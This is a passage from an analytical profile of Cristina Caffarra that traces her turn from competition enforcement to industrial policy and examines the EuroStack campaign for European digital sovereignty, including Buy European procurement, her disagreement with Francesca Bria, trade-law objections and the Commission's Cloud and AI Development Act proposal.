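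The following September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published his report on Europe's weak productivity and investment. In her "safe spaces" essay that December, Caffarra argued that competition authorities should help shape industrial and trade policy. She still admired Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, the American enforcers who had tried to limit corporate power generally, not only high prices. She also accused the British government of surrendering to large technology companies and undoing the work of the Competition and Markets Authority.

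Ten weeks later, in February 2025, Caffarra's tone had changed. She wrote that worrying about future market power in strategic sectors was "a rich-people's problem we can park for a while". The British government had just replaced the authority's chair with a former Amazon executive, and she did not think this was a disaster if it made the authority more pragmatic. She wanted merger control to stay relaxed in sectors such as defence, digital technology and green technology, and she wanted public buyers to be free to favour European suppliers.

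By October she was describing competition enforcement as a minor matter. In *For Digital Competition, Antitrust and Regulation are 'Small Ball'*, Caffarra (2025) argued that Europe had neglected to build its own technology, though she did not want to abandon antitrust or regulation. In *The New Geoeconomics of Hard Power Requires New Tools*, an essay from later that autumn, she wrote that Europe's future did not depend at all on the Commission's case about Google's advertising technology. She still saw concentrated power as a problem, but thought Europe had more urgent ones.

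She gave several reasons for the change. She thought the cases against the platforms had been too late and too timid, and that the DMA would not change enough. She also thought Europe's economy was in worse trouble than most competition specialists had realised. Chinese exporters were taking business from German industry, and she cited an IMF estimate that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of 45% on goods and 110% on services. After Donald Trump returned to office, American pressure made Europe's dependence more dangerous. She called the tariff negotiations of 2025 Europe's "summer of humiliation" and thought the EU had in effect given way on digital regulation too.

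Her position on mergers is the hardest to reconcile with her earlier work. In 2020 she and her co-authors argued that authorities should stop harmful digital mergers in advance because "unscrambling the eggs" later is difficult. In 2025 she wrote that once Europe had built companies of some size, "we will consider what to do with some market power then". The earlier statement concerned a dominant American company and the later one concerned European companies that hardly exist yet, but a merger is no easier to undo because the company is European.

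She has also weakened her case for relaxed merger control. In the autumn essay she conceded that companies were partly wrong to blame merger control for their small size, and that they suffered more from the lack of a true single market, risk capital and customers with a reason to buy European. Heads of competition authorities say much the same when executives ask for looser rules. If they are right, approving more mergers would not help much, and her argument is stronger on public purchasing and investment.

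### Conferences and podcast

The subject of Caffarra's conferences changed in the same way. In December 2019 she held one in Brussels that drew, by her count, a thousand people. Doug Peterson, the attorney general of Nebraska, and Max Miller, from the Iowa attorney general's office, spoke there about the revival of American enforcement. Panelists at a CEPR event, including Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, discussed whether weak competition had contributed to inflation. The theme of her conference in early 2024 was a "New World Order", in which other countries would take up the American campaign against monopoly. The EuroStack conference followed that September.

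On 30 January 2025, at *The Perfect Storm* in Brussels, the heads of the French, German, Dutch, Portuguese and Polish competition authorities discussed how they could help with Draghi's programme and made clear that this should not mean allowing more mergers. James John of the IMF presented the estimate of Europe's internal trade barriers. Six weeks earlier, Caffarra had complained that competition conferences sold speaking slots, used regulators as "bait" for paying guests and rarely invited critics. By 28 January 2026, her Brussels conference was titled *Rebuilding European Sovereignty*, with no mention of competition. On a speaker page, Global Data Innovation claims that the annual event, now known as *Escape Forward*, is the highest-profile of its kind in Europe.

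The podcast of the same name had begun by July 2025. In an early episode, Oren Cass, an American conservative, and Sander Tordoir, a European economist, discussed tariffs and Draghi's proposals. Caffarra also invites people who disagree with her. According to Escape Forward's notes on an episode from about November 2025, her guest was still optimistic about enforcement, while she thought it was "build or bust". Later guests included Julius Krein of the journal *American Affairs*, who discussed American security strategy, and Andreas Klinger, who discussed European innovation in an episode dated 27 February 2026. She has also talked to the economist Luis Garicano about whether AI will eliminate most white-collar jobs within five years.

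## Founding and leading a EuroStack campaign

The name EuroStack comes from "stack", the engineering term for the layers of technology behind a digital service, from chips at the bottom to software and AI at the top. Caffarra's reasons for wanting European companies to supply more of these layers are mainly economic, but she also worries that an American government could cut Europe off from services it depends on.

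### From a conference to a foundation

The campaign began with a conference at the European Parliament on 24 September 2024. Caffarra organised it with Francesca Bria, an innovation economist and former chief technology officer of Barcelona; Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal; Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament; and Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member. According to the EuroStack Initiative, the speakers included a Commission official and people behind India Stack, a set of public systems for identity and payments.

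Caffarra then brought together people from European technology companies. She drafted the group's first paper, dated 10 January 2025, with contributions from four of the conference's speakers. In March the group wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and two of its vice-presidents. More than 80 organisations had signed the letter by the middle of the month, and the number later rose to nearly 300. That spring Caffarra was one of eight main drafters of a white paper, *Deploying the EuroStack*. In May the new German government's coalition programme mentioned EuroStack.

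In October 2025 members of the group set up the foundation that Caffarra chairs. The executives involved from the start include Andy Yen of the email company Proton, Frank Karlitschek of the software company Nextcloud and Wolfgang Oels of the search engine Ecosia. The foundation denies being a lobby, and its advocacy is unpaid. But several of Caffarra's colleagues run companies that would gain sales from the rules they want. Their claims about European products deserve the same scepticism she recommends towards paid economists.

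France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Its official programme included an event on EuroStack the day before, and Caffarra spoke at the summit itself. By July 2026, nearly 500 companies supported the campaign, by her count.

Accounts differ on who started EuroStack. Caffarra wrote in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that she had "formed" it. The magazine *Noema*, introducing Bria's *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, said Bria initiated the project. Others list Sebastiano Toffaletti as a co-founder, or credit the American economist Glen Weyl with coining the name. Toffaletti, who heads an association of small digital companies and contributed to the January paper, applied to trademark the name in 2025, and Caffarra contested the application. In a footnote to the mid-2025 essay *European Digital Sovereignty is an Industrial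 Project*, she credited the four people who had organised the conference with her and wrote that anyone else claiming to be a founder was "making things up". The simplest reading is that five people launched the movement and Caffarra assembled its industry group.

### Buy, sell and fund European

Buy European, the campaign's first demand, would require public bodies to reserve part of their technology spending for European suppliers. In the mid-2025 essay, Caffarra put public spending on IT at €70 billion a year and suggested reserving perhaps 30% of it, or €21 billion. She later suggested 20–30% of €80 billion, or €16–24 billion, in *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*, an interview with HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers. The resulting amounts are similar, but she described the €80 billion as public money that goes to the United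 States, which is inconsistent with her earlier total of €70 billion for all public IT spending. The policy would increase European suppliers' sales by less than the reserved amount, because they already win some of these contracts.

Caffarra argues that European suppliers are weak mainly because they lost their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest American cloud companies, win contracts with discounts and free services and then make it hard for customers to leave. Without the prospect of sales, European companies do not invest in better products.

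Suppose, with invented numbers, that a European company could offer governments a package of cloud storage and office software for €100 per user a year. Serving each user costs €60, and developing and maintaining the package costs €12 million a year, so the company needs 300,000 users to break even. It expects only 100,000 and would lose €8 million a year, so it does not build the package.

Now a government with a million employees reserves 30% of its purchasing for European suppliers. The extra 300,000 users turn the expected loss into a €4 million profit, and the company goes ahead.

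The government pays for this. If its American supplier charges €90 per employee per year, the European package costs €3 million a year more for those 300,000 employees. Moving their files and retraining them might cost another €50 each, or €15 million. The extra cost over a five-year contract would then be €30 million.

The government would get its money back if the new competitor forced the American supplier to cut its annual price for each of the other 700,000 employees by about €8.60. The cost of the policy also depends heavily on how many European suppliers qualify for the reserved contracts. If only one did, it would have no competitor for them and could charge more than €100.

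The foundation's criteria, which board member Stéfane Fermigier explained to HiPEAC, would keep that number down. A supplier's ultimate parent company would have to be based in the EU or a few neighbouring countries, including Switzerland, where Proton is based. The supplier would also have to run its services from Europe, do most of the research on its core technology there, and rely mostly on open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

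The "Sell European" demand is aimed at suppliers. Caffarra conceded to HiPEAC that Europe has no full alternative to Amazon or Microsoft, only "lots of bits and pieces". She wants European companies to agree on common standards, merge, or combine their products into packages. The foundation is compiling a catalogue of European products and introducing suppliers to companies that want to switch. She thinks suppliers will do the hard work of integrating their products only when a customer has specified what it needs and might buy the result.

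"Fund European" means investing more of Europe's savings in its own technology companies. In mid-2025 Caffarra said weak funding was possibly the worst of Europe's barriers. She expects most of the money to come from private investors, though she would accept public money for specific gaps, and the foundation has proposed a fund to invest in other funds. By July 2026 she thought there was plenty of private money for building data centres if customers appeared.

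### The disagreement with Francesca Bria

The movement's most public split is over the role of the state. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a much larger public programme than Caffarra wants. The report lists her as a reviewer and all four contributors to her January paper as contributors, but she later attacked its best-known figure.

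CEPS, a Brussels think tank that supported the EuroStack work, described a fund of about €300 billion over ten years, with money from the EU, national governments, philanthropies and private investors. The fund could start with €10 billion for demonstration projects (CEPS, 2025).

Bria argues that free markets did not create Silicon Valley. American agencies paid for the research behind the internet and GPS, and Pentagon contracts supported young technology companies much as venture capital does. Meanwhile, Europe cut public investment and rejected industrial policy. She also sees infrastructure as political, because whoever controls it can decide whether technology serves a society's goals. In Barcelona, she rewrote the city's purchasing rules to favour open-source software and public control of data. Her report treats data as a common good and would put EU institutions, governments, companies,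 academics and civil society on the programme's steering committee.

Caffarra thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Again*, an essay from about January 2026, she argued that a technology industry needs products that customers will pay for, and that only companies can make them. In her view, public bodies can be useful first customers and patient investors, but they rarely have the technical or business knowledge to decide what to build. The previous summer she wrote that nobody can create a big fund and then say "now give us a cloud". She is impatient with debates about democratic governance, and wrote that saving democracy was "not the headline mission".

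She also complained that the €300 billion figure helped lobbyists for American companies portray EuroStack as an unaffordable plan to replace everything. In *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe* (Caffarra 2026), published that July, she said the figure understated the cost of replacing the whole stack and was a good reason not to try. Bria had called EuroStack a "moonshot" when Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack a European alternative for digital sovereignty* presented the report, but Caffarra wants it to be "organic, opportunistic, incremental".

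Her account of the plan is not entirely fair. She imagined the Commission spending €300 billion indiscriminately, but CEPS expected some of the money to be private, and Bria and colleagues, like her, wanted less bureaucracy. The fund's breadth is a real weakness, though. Even Open Future, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, discussed the fund in *EuroStack* under the heading "Everything everywhere all at once?"

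Caffarra and Bria both want public bodies to buy European and favour open-source software, and neither wants Europe to cut itself off. Bria's account of Pentagon contracts supports Caffarra's first demand as well as Bria's own fund, and Caffarra herself cites how public purchasing helped American companies. That history fits less well with Caffarra's claim in July 2026 that EuroStack "must be a private initiative or bust".

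### Objections and replies

On the eve of the Berlin summit, Radic (2025) argued in *Digital Sovereignty* that Europe depends on American technology because it has not produced credible substitutes. Radic warned that taxpayers in indebted countries would pay to recreate services they can already buy at competitive prices, and might get worse ones. Radic pointed to Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project that became expensive and bureaucratic, and preferred to cut regulation and complete the single market. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, added that suppliers sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow.

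In *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts*, an essay from about February 2026, Caffarra denied that American products are always better or that switching must be expensive. She wrote that American suppliers with market power overcharge most users and put up barriers to leaving, but she gave no price comparisons. She blames the Commission for the failure of Gaia-X because it let the hyperscalers take part.

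Caffarra admits that European products have gaps, but she predicts that the products will improve once suppliers have customers. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, called this kind of policy a bet. It succeeds only if extra demand makes European suppliers competitive and the benefit exceeds the harm to customers who use weaker products in the meantime.

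Caffarra responds to the charge of protectionism by saying that she would reserve only part of public spending and that the United States has had a Buy American Act since 1933. She also says her plan would increase competition. It might do so in the market as a whole, but it would reduce competition for the reserved contracts because American companies could not bid for them.

Caffarra has changed how she answers the trade-law objection to Buy European. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, the EU has promised suppliers from many countries equal access to public contracts. In mid-2025 she denied that Buy European would break WTO rules, called the objection "a complete red herring" and wrote that the United States would not sue. In the February essay she relied on a treaty article that lets EU governments protect their essential security interests. She also quoted Beth Baltzan,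 a former American trade adviser, who cited research that found the EU had complied with fewer than 40% of the WTO rulings against it.

Baltzan's figure suggests that the EU could get away with a breach, not that there would be none. The security exception suits defence systems better than ordinary office software. Baltzan also explained that a country that wins a WTO case may retaliate if the loser does not comply, and the think tank Bruegel had warned that Japan or Britain might bring a case. Caffarra replies that Europe should refuse to be bullied, but she does not estimate what retaliation would cost.

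Caffarra rejects some critics' accusation that EuroStack is trying to separate Europe from American technology altogether, and wrote that "decouple" was "a word we at EuroStack never used". She told HiPEAC that European companies had shrunk to 10–20% of the market in several segments, and asked whether they could reach 30–40%, which would still leave most of the market to foreign suppliers.

### Artificial intelligence

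In her July 2026 essay, Caffarra complained that people were bringing their favourite topics into the debate about digital sovereignty, including access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. She sees AI as one use of the stack, a combination of cloud services, software and data. In her view, AI that depends on a hyperscaler's cloud is not sovereign, even if a company uses that cloud only to run a finished model.

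She accepted that Europe cannot currently create an AI laboratory to match the top three American ones, and that most of the value will come from computing power and the core models. But she objected to Europeans who declare the race lost, since she does not think there is a race to win. She thinks Europeans could develop alternatives to today's large language models, even from a few steps behind, and sees an opportunity in smaller, specialised models.

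Caffarra was most hostile to the idea of a bargain in which hyperscalers would build data centres in Europe, encouraged by permits and cheap French nuclear power, and Europe would get access to frontier models in return. She called this "horrifying and unnecessary". She argued that Washington could still withdraw the models, and that European companies know how to build data centres themselves. They struggle to find customers, whereas a hyperscaler can fill a new data centre with its existing ones. She did not explain how Europeans who need a frontier model should get one without such a deal.

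### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Governments would have to assess how foreign interference could affect cloud-based public services, and buy from suppliers that offer a matching level of protection. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the second requires a supplier to demonstrate independence from other countries. The third adds European ownership and control, and the fourth requires control of the whole supply chain.

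This is much less than Caffarra asked for. According to Meyers, the Commission estimates that the rules would close 1–10% of government cloud contracts to non-EU providers, while Caffarra wants to reserve 20–30% of all public IT spending. Meyers puts member states' agreements with the American cloud giants at €10.8 billion or more, and 1–10% of that would be €108 million to €1.1 billion. Caffarra's figure is €16–24 billion, but it covers much more than cloud services.

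The Commission justifies excluding foreign companies as protection against spying and against a "kill switch", an order from abroad to cut off a service. Caffarra takes these risks seriously, but her purpose is to use public purchasing to make European companies grow. Meyers doubted that CADA would help them grow much. To win the most sensitive contracts, European suppliers would have to show that no foreign company or country controls any of their software components, which few could do today. Large American companies might meet the requirements at the lower levels more easily than small European ones.

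Caffarra wrote in July that the Commission's package had "disappointed", noting without going into detail that there was still no obligation to buy European. She was more encouraged by customers that were switching anyway, such as Airbus, which had chosen the French cloud company Scaleway, and the Dutch central bank, which had chosen Germany's StackIt. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, argued in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the proposal went too far because it would exclude trusted suppliers over the location of their headquarters.

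Caffarra does not claim to have shaped CADA, and her fellowship at the Commission's industry department is not evidence that she did. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that Draghi had already recommended such an act in his 2024 report.

In December 2026 CADA was still a proposal and needed approval from both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Parliament's draft report appeared on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reported that Connect Europe, a telecoms association, welcomed the draft's general direction but urged caution about extending mandatory requirements to private companies that run critical services. Such an extension would go beyond Caffarra's 2025 proposal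 of mandates for public buyers and incentives for private ones.
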